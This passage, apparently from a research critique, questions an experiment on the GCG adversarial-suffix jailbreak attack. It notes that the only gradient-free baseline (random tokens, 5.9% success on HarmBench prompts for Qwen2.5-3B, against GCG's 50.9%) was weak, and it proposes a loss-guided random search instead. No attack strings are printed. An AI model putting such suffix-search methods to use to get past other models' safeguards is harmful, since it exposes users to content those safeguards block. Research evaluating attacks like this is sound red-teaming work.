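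The experiment also doesn't show how much GCG needs either kind of gradient. Its only gradient-free baseline was a random string of tokens with no search, which succeeded on 5.9% of HarmBench prompts for Qwen2.5-3B. A search that selects among random candidates by their true loss would have been a better test. It needs no fitted formula, and if it had matched the 50.9%, there would have been no reason to compute the backward pass or its prediction.
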